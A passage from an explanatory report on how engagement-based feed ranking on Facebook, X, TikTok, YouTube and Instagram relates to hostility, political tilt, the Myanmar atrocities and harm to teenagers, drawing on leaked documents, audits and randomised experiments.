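Facebook disputed the press accounts. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" of the company's motives. According to Fortune (2021), Zuckerberg wrote that he knew of no technology company that sets out to make people angry, and argued that advertisers do not want to appear beside angry content. Both men defended the company's intentions, but the employees had complained that the formula rewarded anger regardless of intent and that managers were slow to act once they knew. Lars Backstrom, the engineering vice president,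 came closer to accepting this complaint when he said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit such abuse.

The company's spokespeople had a better argument about polarisation. They pointed out that American divisions were growing long before Facebook existed, and that polarisation had not risen everywhere Facebook was popular. This is evidence against a ranking change being the main source of political division, but it doesn't show whether the change made political posts on Facebook nastier.

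### Myanmar

The gravest accusation against Facebook concerns Myanmar. A military campaign that began there in August 2017 killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Soldiers, officials and nationalist monks had used Facebook for years to spread hatred of the Rohingya.

Three investigations of Facebook's role differ in how much they blame its ranking. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that social media had played a significant role. It called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It also judged the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission did not measure how far posts had led to violence, and asked for an independent examination of that question. It mainly criticised the people who used the platform to spread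 hate and Facebook's failure to stop them.

Facebook commissioned the second investigation from the consultancy BSR, which also reported in 2018. BSR concluded that people had used the platform to incite violence offline, and Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this. BSR's recommendations dealt largely with enforcement, local expertise and human rights policy, so BSR too treated the failure mostly as a moderation problem.

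Amnesty International went much further in 2022, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified and promoted hatred of the Rohingya, and that Meta (the parent company's name since 2021) had substantially contributed to the abuses against them and owed them compensation. Amnesty drew on interviews with Rohingya, earlier investigations and the leaked documents. It could not estimate how much the ranking added, because it had no comparison between what users in Myanmar saw and what they would have seen in an unranked feed.

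Accounts of Haugen's testimony sometimes mention Myanmar alongside the 2018 change, as DW does. The change cannot have caused the worst killings, which took place in August and September 2017, months before the MSI announcement. An earlier version of the ranking might have contributed, since Facebook was already ordering posts by predicted engagement. By April 2020 Facebook had begun weakening downstream MSI in Myanmar, which suggests that its staff thought the term dangerous there. It is well established that Facebook hosted incitement and responded badly. Amnesty's claim about amplification is plausible, given what employees found elsewhere, but it remains an inference in Myanmar's case.

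### The 2020 election experiments

A set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election could show what would have happened to the same users under a different ranking, which the leaked documents and public data cannot. Seventeen outside researchers worked with Meta on 16 planned studies, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the project, and the first four papers appeared in July 2023.

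In the experiment most relevant to ranking, Andrew Guess and co-authors randomly assigned consenting users to either their usual ranked feed or a reverse-chronological one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, for three months from late September 2020. The researchers observed what participants saw and did, and surveyed their opinions.

The chronological feed changed what people saw considerably, with mixed effects. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reports that it significantly increased content from moderate friends. It also contained fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political content and more from sources that Facebook considered untrustworthy, according to Michigan Public (2023). The NYU researcher Laura Edelson, who was not involved, told the broadcaster that this was strong evidence that the algorithm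 "is biased towards the extremes" in politics. The findings on moderate sources support her view, but the ranked feed also showed less content from untrustworthy sources, probably because of its quality terms.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. The feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other), polarisation over issues, or political knowledge.

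Two companion experiments, each with roughly 23,000 Facebook users, also lasted three months and altered the feed in other ways. One removed reshared posts. Participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news by the end, but they were no less polarised. The other cut posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. Participants saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not measurably change. These results count against the view that reshares or echo chambers polarise people quickly.

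### The dispute over the emergency changes

While the experiment was still running after the election, Facebook changed the ranked feed with temporary "break-glass" measures against false claims of voter fraud. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and co-authors argued that Guess and co-authors had not accounted for this. Bagchi's group estimated that the share of misinformation in users' ranked feeds fell by about a quarter while the measures were in force. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation, even though the study had partly compared the chronological feed with an emergency version of the ranked feed.

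Guess and co-authors stood by their results in a reply. Their paper had described the algorithm as it operated during the study, and had cautioned that its effects might differ in other circumstances. Fraxanet and colleagues see the episode as a wider problem for research on platforms, because companies seldom disclose such adjustments in full, even to academics working with them.

Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for those three months, since both groups lived through the same election and the only planned difference was the feed. But the objection weakens any claim about how Facebook's ranking treats untrustworthy sources in normal times. It also affects the finding about attitudes, though less directly. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed milder, the two groups had more similar experiences than they would have had in an ordinary year, and a difference in their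 opinions would have been harder to detect.

Facebook had already weakened downstream MSI for political and health posts in the spring, and it set the weight of angry reactions to zero in the month the experiment began. The ranking that had alarmed its employees in 2018 and 2019 was therefore no longer fully in place, and the experiment would not have tested the original MSI formula even without the emergency measures.

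### What switching a feed off can show

The experiments are still evidence against some popular claims. If a ranked feed kept its users polarised from day to day, their opinions would have softened once it was removed, and three months and more than 20,000 people should have been enough to detect the change. The researchers could have missed a small effect, but a large one that reverses quickly now seems unlikely, at least for American adults in 2020.

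However, the effects of a ranked feed may persist after the feed changes. Most participants had used one for years, and they kept what they had learned from it and the accounts it had led them to follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the Meta study and offers evidence from X that switching a ranked feed on can have an effect even when switching it off does not.

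The experiments also could not detect the kind of drift that the Polish and Spanish parties described, because both groups saw posts by the same authors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of political posts are hostile before a ranking change. The new ranking slightly favours hostile posts, and once parties learn this, they write more of them and the figure rises to 20%. The ranked feed then contains 24% and the chronological feed 20%. An experiment that moves some users between the feeds would find a difference of four percentage points, although hostile posts in the ranked feed have risen by 14 points since before the change. For this reason, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, expect a better ranking to have larger effects if a whole platform adopts it, since authors would then have different incentives.

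A chronological feed is also a poor substitute for a harmless feed. It showed participants less incivility but more content from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these two changes on their opinions may have partly cancelled out. To test whether hostile posts in particular affect people, researchers have to change the amount of hostility and keep the rest of the feed the same.

The null results also come from a country where most voters had firm opinions about the candidates and heard about them constantly from television, friends and other websites. Three months of a different feed may have little effect on such voters. It could matter more where people depend on Facebook for most of their news, as they did in Myanmar, but nobody has run a comparable experiment there.

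## What the engagement-based feed on Twitter and X amplifies

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Outsiders can therefore compare the two without the company's permission, whereas researchers needed Meta's help to change what Facebook users saw. Three independent teams have compared the feeds since Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and the company made its own comparison earlier.

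### Two feeds for the same user

Milli and colleagues compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each participant's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the chronological feed. Participants then rated the posts from both feeds, mixed in random order. They could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

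Participants judged how angry, anxious, sad or happy each post's author seemed, and how the post made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked people on the left or right, and whether it made them feel better or worse about either side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 SD). They were also more partisan and contained more out-group animosity (0.24 SD each), and made readers feel worse about the other political side (0.17 SD).

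In the ranked feeds, 62% of political posts expressed at least slight anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds. Out-group animosity appeared in 44% of political posts in the ranked feeds and 37% in the chronological feeds. About 38% of the ranked political posts made readers feel worse about the other side, compared with 34% of the chronological ones. A user who switched to the chronological feed would therefore still have seen many hostile posts.

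Readers also felt slightly happier after reading ranked posts, by 0.12 SD, so the ranking did not favour only unpleasant material. With political posts, however, the main difference was anger. Authors expressed 0.75 SD more anger in the ranked feed, and readers felt angrier but no happier.

Readers may misjudge a post because of their own politics, so the researchers also asked GPT-4, a language model, the questions about authors and content. It gave usable answers for 24,998 of the 28,301 different posts. It rated the ranked posts as angrier by 0.55 SD, more partisan by 0.19 SD and more hostile to the out-group by 0.25 SD, close to what readers reported. Its anger ratings for the ranked political posts were even higher than the readers' ratings. GPT-4 could not see images or linked pages and has its own biases, but it and the readers are unlikely to have made the same mistakes.

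The ranked feed showed many users more posts from the other political side than the chronological feed did. Right-leaning posts made up 16% of the political posts that left-leaning users saw in the ranked feed, twice their share in the chronological feed. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning posts was 21% in both feeds. The added exposure may partly explain why readers felt worse about the other side.

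### What users said they wanted

Participants wanted to see posts like 65% of those in the ranked feed and 63% of those in the chronological feed, a difference of only 0.06 SD in favour of the algorithm. For political posts, the shares were 56% in the ranked feed and 60% in the chronological feed. Participants rejected 22% of the political posts in the ranked feed and 16% of those in the chronological feed, and on average they rated the ranked ones 0.18 SD lower.

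Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm served users' revealed preferences better than their stated ones, especially in politics. Their conclusion is fair, but participants still wanted most of the political posts the algorithm chose and would have been only slightly better off without it.

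The researchers then built a third feed from the same posts. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty posts 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest. For a fourth feed, they also subtracted half a point from any post with out-group animosity. This penalty could only break ties, so a hostile post that the participant wanted still ranked above a post without animosity that they were indifferent to. The table compares the engagement-based feed and these two feeds with the chronological one, in standard deviations.

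| | Twitter's ranked feed | Stated preferences | Stated preferences, hostility breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Feelings toward the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The stated-preference feed contained much less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, mainly because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side appeared in 33% of its political posts, almost the same as the 34% in Twitter's ranked feed. It also contained fewer posts from the other side and the highest share of posts from the reader's own side. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore show users more content that they already agree with.

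Ranking hostile posts lower when posts tied largely solved this problem. Attacks on the other side fell to 17% of political posts, and the feed satisfied participants' stated preferences just as well. This suggests that many people accept hostility towards their opponents without particularly wanting it.

The analysis of these alternative feeds was exploratory. Each feed was drawn from only about twenty posts, half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected. A user might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been any in the pool. Platforms also rarely know what users think of individual posts, so a real feed would have to predict this.

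Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by engagement increased exposure to people of the user's own race or religion and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. The results probably differ because people still endorse a preference for their own political side when they reflect on it, but are less willing to defend a preference for their own race.

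### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 to find out whether the feed changes users' opinions. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

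At the start, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once. Within each group, they compared people who switched to the other feed with people who stayed on the same one.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
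| Prioritised issues such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

People who switched to the ranked feed gave more conservative answers to all three questions than those who stayed on the chronological one. Their answers ended up close to those of long-standing users of the ranked feed. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. That would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile, which is a small change for one person but could matter across a large electorate.

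Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The estimate was 0.02 SD, which could be due to chance. A small sample doesn't explain this, because this comparison had three times as many participants as the other. Neither switch changed party allegiance or affective polarisation (feelings about the two parties), although participants' views on current issues did shift.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative accounts, by 0.17 SD, especially those of political activists, but did not follow more liberal ones. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these follows still affect what a user sees after the algorithm is off.

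The researchers tested this by collecting the posts that participants would have seen in a chronological feed at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was nine percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. There was no such difference before the experiment. This evidence comes from a smaller group, the 599 participants who ran the necessary browser extension at the end.

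Differences between the two groups of users may also explain the result. People who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and were on average older, better educated and more interested in news. The result did not change when the researchers adjusted for these characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire to control one's own feed, which might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one. Switching on the engagement-based feed may therefore have a different effect on the majority who never change the default.

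This is some of the best evidence that a feed can change its users, because the researchers assigned feeds at random and measured opinions outside the feed. It isn't evidence of manipulation, because an activist may persuade a reader with good arguments or false ones, and the experiment did not distinguish between them. The experiment also doesn't show that X's algorithm gained anything from users becoming more conservative.

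### The tilt to the right before Musk

For participants who ran the extension, Gauthier and colleagues also collected the first 100 posts in each feed. A language model classified 17.1% of posts in the ranked feed as conservative, compared with 14.6% in the chronological feed. The difference was smaller for liberal posts, at 33.0% in the ranked feed and 32.0% in the chronological one. Democrats also saw a larger share of conservative posts in the ranked feed, though they saw few in either.

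The tilt predates Musk's ownership of Twitter. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used a long-running experiment by the company. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the chronological feed. In 2020 this group still included nearly two million accounts active each day. The researchers, who worked for Twitter or consulted for it, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed.

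They measured how many users in each group saw at least one post from a given set, such as all posts by one party's legislators:

**amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological users reached) − 1**

Amplification of 0% means both groups are equally likely to see the posts, and 100% means the ranked-feed users are twice as likely. The study covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six countries, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, there was no significant difference.

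However, individual right-wing politicians did not receive significantly more amplification than individual left-wing ones. Both findings can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians, and the ranked feed doubles each politician's audience from 100 people to 200. In the chronological feed, the two politicians in each party reach different people, so each party reaches 200. If the ranked feed shows both left-wing politicians to the same 200 people, their party still reaches 200. If it shows the two right-wing politicians to different people, their party reaches 400, an amplification of 100%.

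Huszár and colleagues found no sign that the algorithm favoured extreme parties. In countries with sizeable far-left or far-right parties, it generally amplified them less than moderate ones. It amplified strongly partisan American news sources more than centrist ones, with a slight advantage for the right. The finding about parties is compatible with the partisan posts that Milli's participants saw, because a politician from a moderate party can write a very partisan post.

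The comparison probably understates the effect of ranking, because users with the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through the ranked feed and shared. Twitter also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm changed during the experiment and partly because of it. The researchers could not determine why the right did better, but suggested that parties' different strategies on Twitter might be the reason.

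### An audit by language-model agents

In November 2024, just after Musk had backed the winning presidential candidate, a third independent team audited the feed without recruiting users. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 X accounts, each controlled by the language model GPT-4o. They gave the accounts 14 personas based on census data and a survey of American political types. Each persona specified traits such as the imaginary user's age, education and politics.

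Each agent first chose accounts to follow from X's suggestions. For 24 days, it then browsed the ranked and chronological feeds four times a day each, for about ten minutes at a time. It read every post and decided whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or do nothing. The agents wrote no posts. Together they viewed posts more than 200,000 times.

The main advantage of such agents over human participants is that researchers know the agents' politics in advance. An agent's persona stays the same whatever X shows it. Researchers can infer something about a real user's politics from their clicks, but the feed has already influenced those clicks. The next table shows how much more or less common each kind of content was in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

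| | Share of chronological feed | All agents | Left-leaning agents | Right-leaning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

*Could be due to chance.

The large percentage increases in toxic posts start from a low base: across all agents, toxic content rose from 3.9% of posts to about 5.4%. More surprisingly, the feed gave left-leaning agents more right-leaning posts but no more left-leaning ones. An algorithm that only matched users with agreeable content should have done the opposite. Morosini and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithm favours right-leaning content in general. It might also have learned that left-leaning users react to posts that annoy them, which would fit the rise in toxic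 content for those agents.

The team also changed the apparent age, gender or location of some accounts while keeping their behaviour the same. Averaged over all personas, this made little difference. The direction of the effect varied between personas more than chance would explain, but the team treats this analysis as exploratory.

It is unclear how well these results apply to people. The accounts were all new, and the researchers told the agents to react to at least one post in five to give X data to learn from. GPT-4o may also like posts and follow accounts that a real person with the same profile would ignore. Still, the audit's findings match those of Gauthier and colleagues, who found that the ranked feed is more political and tilts to the right, and those of Milli and colleagues, who found that it is more hostile.

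### Engagement, authors or owner

All of these studies compare whole feeds, and X's two feeds differ in several ways. Predicted engagement determines much of the order in the ranked feed, but that feed also draws on a wider pool of authors, shows older posts and follows any special rules the company adds. Each of these differences could raise its share of angry or conservative posts.

The easiest difference to see between the ranked and chronological feeds is whose posts they show. In Milli and colleagues' data, 57% of the posts in the ranked feed came from accounts that participants followed, compared with 69% in the chronological feed. The chronological figure is below 100% probably because followed accounts repost other people. Some of the ranked feed's extra hostility may therefore come from accounts the user doesn't follow. A platform could remove those accounts' posts and still rank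 by engagement, or keep them and rank in another way, but these comparisons can't show which would help more.

The chronological feed is also biased, because it favours whoever posts most often. Reuters had 532 posts in the participants' chronological feeds and only 14 in their ranked feeds. Gauthier and colleagues found that news outlets' share of posts fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the ranked one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. News agencies tend to write calmly, so a feed with fewer of their posts will look angrier on average even if the algorithm doesn't favour anger. Engagement could still be the reason their posts are ranked lower, since a plain headline may attract few likes or replies. But a rule against links or a limit on frequent posters would also reduce the number of news agency posts.

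The owner's influence is most visible in Musk's own posts, which appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds that Milli and colleagues collected and 151 times in the chronological ones. He wrote about 8% of the posts in the ranked feeds, and no other account gained nearly as much from ranking. The technology newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had added code to boost his posts, which Musk denied.

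A rough calculation suggests that he was not the main source of the anger. His extra posts made up about seven percentage points of the ranked feed, and the share of posts that expressed anger was nearly eight points higher there. To account for that difference, almost all of his extra posts would have had to be angry and to have replaced posts that weren't, which seems unlikely, though he may have contributed. An owner can also influence a feed less visibly, for example by changing the weights in its formula or by attracting some users and driving others away.

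The stated-preference feed provides the best evidence that the ranking criterion itself matters. It drew its ten posts from those in the other two feeds, and they were far less angry than Twitter's ten. Twitter could therefore have shown these users calmer posts from the same pool. The comparison does not isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because Twitter's other rules also helped choose its ten posts. A cleaner test would take one set of candidate posts and vary only the ranking criterion, as researchers have begun to do with browser extensions that rerank users' feeds.

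Engagement optimisation probably explains much of why the ranked feed is angrier. In 2023, Twitter gave replies far more weight than likes or reposts, and angry political posts tend to attract replies. The evidence that engagement optimisation caused the conservative tilt is weaker. The tilt appeared under two owners, which counts against Musk being the only cause, but conservative posts may have drawn more reactions for reasons that varied with the country, the year and who was using the platform.

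### X's ranking since these studies

The latest of these data are from November 2024, and X has since changed its algorithm. The code and notes it published in 2026 still use a weighted sum of predicted reactions, but with fifteen reactions instead of the ten Twitter used in April 2023. The negative weights on blocks, mutes and reports could hold back some hostile material, but a post that angers people into replying without making them block its author could still score well.

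The published code does not show whether the present feed is more or less hostile than the one in these studies. As Morosini and colleagues argue, the patterns an audit looks for often arise from what a system optimises and do not appear in its code. Someone would have to compare the two feeds again to find out.

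## Recommendation audits and harm to young users on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram

TikTok is harder to study than X because its main feed, For You, consists largely of videos by people the user doesn't follow and has no chronological version to compare it with. To find out where TikTok's recommendations lead, researchers have mostly created their own accounts and recorded what the platform showed them. Others have done the same on YouTube. Many of them were testing the claim that recommendations pull people down a "rabbit hole".

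Recommendations can drift in two ways. They may escalate, so that someone who starts with a mainstream conservative video is watching white nationalists a few months later. Or they may narrow, so that someone who lingers on a video about dieting sees more and more dieting videos, none more extreme than the first. Escalation was the main worry about YouTube in the late 2010s, while the main worry about teenagers on TikTok and Instagram is narrowing. A feed that narrows to chess is harmless, so an audit that finds narrowing is evidence of harm only when combined with information about the subject and the viewer.

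### How an audit with controlled accounts works

Like the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues, these studies use sock puppet accounts, each with fixed interests. Researchers signal those interests to the platform by searching for and watching matching videos. The account then browses its feed according to a fixed rule, and the researchers count what appears.

An audit's browsing rule has a large effect on its result. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok, one of which lingered on sad videos and hurried past the rest. After 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos it received were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot. This is a fair response to any claim about typical users, but the experiment showed how fast the feed can narrow for someone who watches this way.

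Audits that use test accounts can't show how the videos affect a real viewer's mood or opinions, or how many real users behave as the accounts do. The accounts are also usually new, and a platform may experiment more with new users than with long-standing ones.

### The 2026 TikTok audit

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts through American internet connections. Most represented a user with a view on the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Cooking served as a neutral comparison.

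Each account first searched for videos that matched its interests, watched 25 per interest in full, and liked and bookmarked them. After a day's wait, it browsed For You for about an hour a day. The language model GPT-4.1 classified whether each video suited the account, based on its title, description and transcript. The account watched suitable videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two. On hand-labelled videos, the model got the topic right at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90% of the time.

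The accounts differed in what they had learned to like:

- 32 accounts started with both cooking and one side of a contested topic.
- 32 accounts started with one side of a contested topic only, but watched cooking videos whenever TikTok offered them.
- 4 accounts watched left-wing and right-wing political videos equally.

The researchers tracked three kinds of drift: how much of the feed matched any of the account's interests, how much of the matching part was about the contested topic rather than cooking, and how the videos on the contested topic were split between its two sides.

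For the accounts that started with both interests, about 70% of the feed soon matched those interests, but nearly all of the matching videos were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the contested topic after three days made little difference. Results for the accounts that started with only a contested topic varied widely by topic. The table gives totals for the eight accounts on each topic over 15 days.

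| Topic | Videos on the topic | Course of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few videos at the start, then mostly cooking by the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | Rose at first, but cooking led after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead of cooking throughout |

Popularity alone doesn't explain these differences, because vaccination and US politics both have very popular hashtags. TikTok's rules against medical and climate misinformation may be part of the explanation, but videos supporting climate action also disappeared, so the feed seems to have excluded the whole subject. Accounts that had watched videos debunking the flat-earth theory received only about eight videos on it on average, so most of the 735 went to accounts that had watched videos promoting it.

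This is evidence against a general tendency to promote whatever divides people. But cooking videos are plentiful and the accounts liked every one they saw, so TikTok was giving them something they had rewarded. The Journal's sad account gave TikTok no such alternative, which may be why its feed narrowed further than any in the 2026 audit, where the share of matching videos levelled off at about 80%. A lonely teenager might behave like either kind of account.

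Political accounts mostly received videos from the side they had started with, and this imbalance did not grow over time. The four accounts that watched both sides saw far more left-leaning videos than right-leaning ones. On a scale from 1 (only right-leaning) to −1 (only left-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days. If the scale is a simple difference between the two shares, the left-leaning share rose from 85% to 90%. Pecher and colleagues call this a small drift and note that events in the United States in January 2026 may have caused it. Four accounts are too few to establish a political bias. In earlier audits around the 2024 election, TikTok leaned to the right, so any tilt may depend on what is in the news.

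### Who watches extreme videos on YouTube

Audits of YouTube have found some escalation. A 2023 audit by Muhammad Haroon and co-authors used about 100,000 sock puppets. It found that for accounts with very right-wing watch histories, the share of recommendations from problematic channels grew as the accounts followed the recommendations, though it remained small. Researchers have to observe real users to learn whether they follow such a path.

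For a 2023 paper in *Science Advances*, Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and co-authors collected browsing data and survey answers from 1,181 Americans in 2020. Fewer than 1% of participants accounted for about 80% of the sample's time on extremist YouTube channels. These viewers tended to have scored high on racial and gender resentment beforehand. Many subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites, while people who didn't subscribe rarely saw the channels recommended.

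The finding makes it unlikely that YouTube was converting large numbers of ordinary viewers in 2020. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, because YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce borderline content. Some subscribers may also have discovered their favourite channels through a recommendation long before the study began.

To separate the algorithm's effect from viewers' own choices, Homa Hosseinmardi and co-authors (2024) built bots that first replayed a real user's viewing history. Some bots then kept copying the user, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material on average, and the difference was largest for those with the most partisan histories. Heavy viewers of partisan videos were therefore choosing more partisan material than the algorithm would have recommended. When a bot switched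 to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

Neither study measured how recommendations affect opinions. Naijia Liu, Matthew Baum and co-authors measured this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, published in 2025. They built a video site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage, and altered the recommendations. Some participants saw a balanced selection, while others saw a slanted one or a sequence that grew more extreme. The changes influenced what people watched but had little effect on their policy views.

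The paper argues that people who claim that algorithms polarise viewers now have to prove it. That seems right for large, quick effects, but the sessions were short, and the paper acknowledges that academic experiments can't detect very small effects. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, which did find a shift in opinions, lasted seven weeks and let participants change whom they followed.

### What the companies found out about teenagers

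These studies mostly concern adults and politics. With teenagers, the worry is compulsive use and repeated exposure to material on thinness, self-harm or despair. Either could harm a teenager without changing their opinions.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the companies, which can match survey answers with what each person saw. In 2021 Frances Haugen disclosed a slide on which Instagram researchers wrote that "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Meta replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Body image was the exception. The survey asked teenagers to judge causes for themselves, which people do poorly.

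A later Meta study, which Reuters reported in October 2025, measured exposure directly. The researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and sampled three months of what they had seen on Instagram. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using it, 10.5% of the content was what Meta called "eating disorder adjacent". Among the others, the figure was 3.3%. The researchers noted that this did not show Instagram had made anyone feel worse. Unhappy teenagers may seek out such posts, or they may pause on them and the algorithm may then show them more. If both happen, the most vulnerable users see the most harmful material.

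Lawsuits have also revealed internal TikTok documents. According to a Kentucky court filing that NPR read in 2024, the company had determined that a user is likely to form a habit after watching 260 videos, which can take under 35 minutes. A tool meant to help teenagers limit their time reduced daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. TikTok said the filing relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents. Those objections do not easily explain the tool's figures, but the figures show only that this remedy failed.

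### Correlations outside the companies

Academic surveys tend to find weak links between overall screen use and well-being. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed data on 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being (a correlation of about 0.06). Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and co-authors replied in 2022 that this average mixed boys with girls and television with social media, and that the association was considerably stronger for girls who used social media.

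Whether young people use their phones compulsively may matter more than how long they use them. Yunyu Xiao and co-authors (2025) followed 4,285 American children from around the age of ten. Those whose social media use became increasingly compulsive, with signs such as feeling upset when they couldn't use it, later had more than twice the risk of suicidal behaviour of those with low compulsive use. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behaviour. However, a troubled child may turn to a phone for relief, so compulsive use could be an early symptom as well as a cause.

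Evidence on self-harm content has the same weakness. Florian Arendt and co-authors (2019) surveyed 729 young American adults twice. They found that 43% had seen self-harm on Instagram, mostly by accident, and that those who had seen it were more likely to report harming themselves by the second survey. The inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, examined a single case in much more depth. In the last six months of her life, she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 items on Instagram, and about 2,100 of them concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. In 2022 the coroner concluded that online material had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way, and noted that algorithms had selected some of it without her asking for it.

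Scott Griffiths and co-authors (2024) compared the TikTok feeds of people with and without eating disorders. Those with a disorder received far more videos about dieting and appearance. Their symptoms were also more closely related to the slant of their feeds than to the slant of the videos they liked. This suggests TikTok's recommender system was responding to something other than likes, probably viewing time.

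### Randomised studies

Only random assignment can rule out that unhappy people use social media differently. In the largest such study, Hunt Allcott and co-authors (2025) paid Americans to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional well-being improved by 0.060 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.041 among Instagram users. Either change would move a person from the median to about the 52nd percentile. In an exploratory analysis, the benefit of leaving Instagram was larger among women under 25, but the study included no children.

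Helen Thai and co-authors (2023) asked half of a group of 220 distressed young people aged 17 to 25, including students, to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. Their satisfaction with their appearance rose from 2.95 to 3.15 on a five-point scale, and barely changed in the other half. The participants knew what the researchers were asking of them, which may have influenced their answers.

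Meta ran a similar test. According to court documents made public in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta abandoned the project and says it did so because the method was flawed. Participants who expect a break to help may report that it did, which is also a problem for the academic experiments.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) temporarily paid about 2,000 American adults to reduce their use of social media and other apps. Participants continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that past use creates habits. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' account of moreish content. The estimate depends on the researchers' model of behaviour, though, and teenagers' habits may differ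 from adults'.

### The dispute over causation

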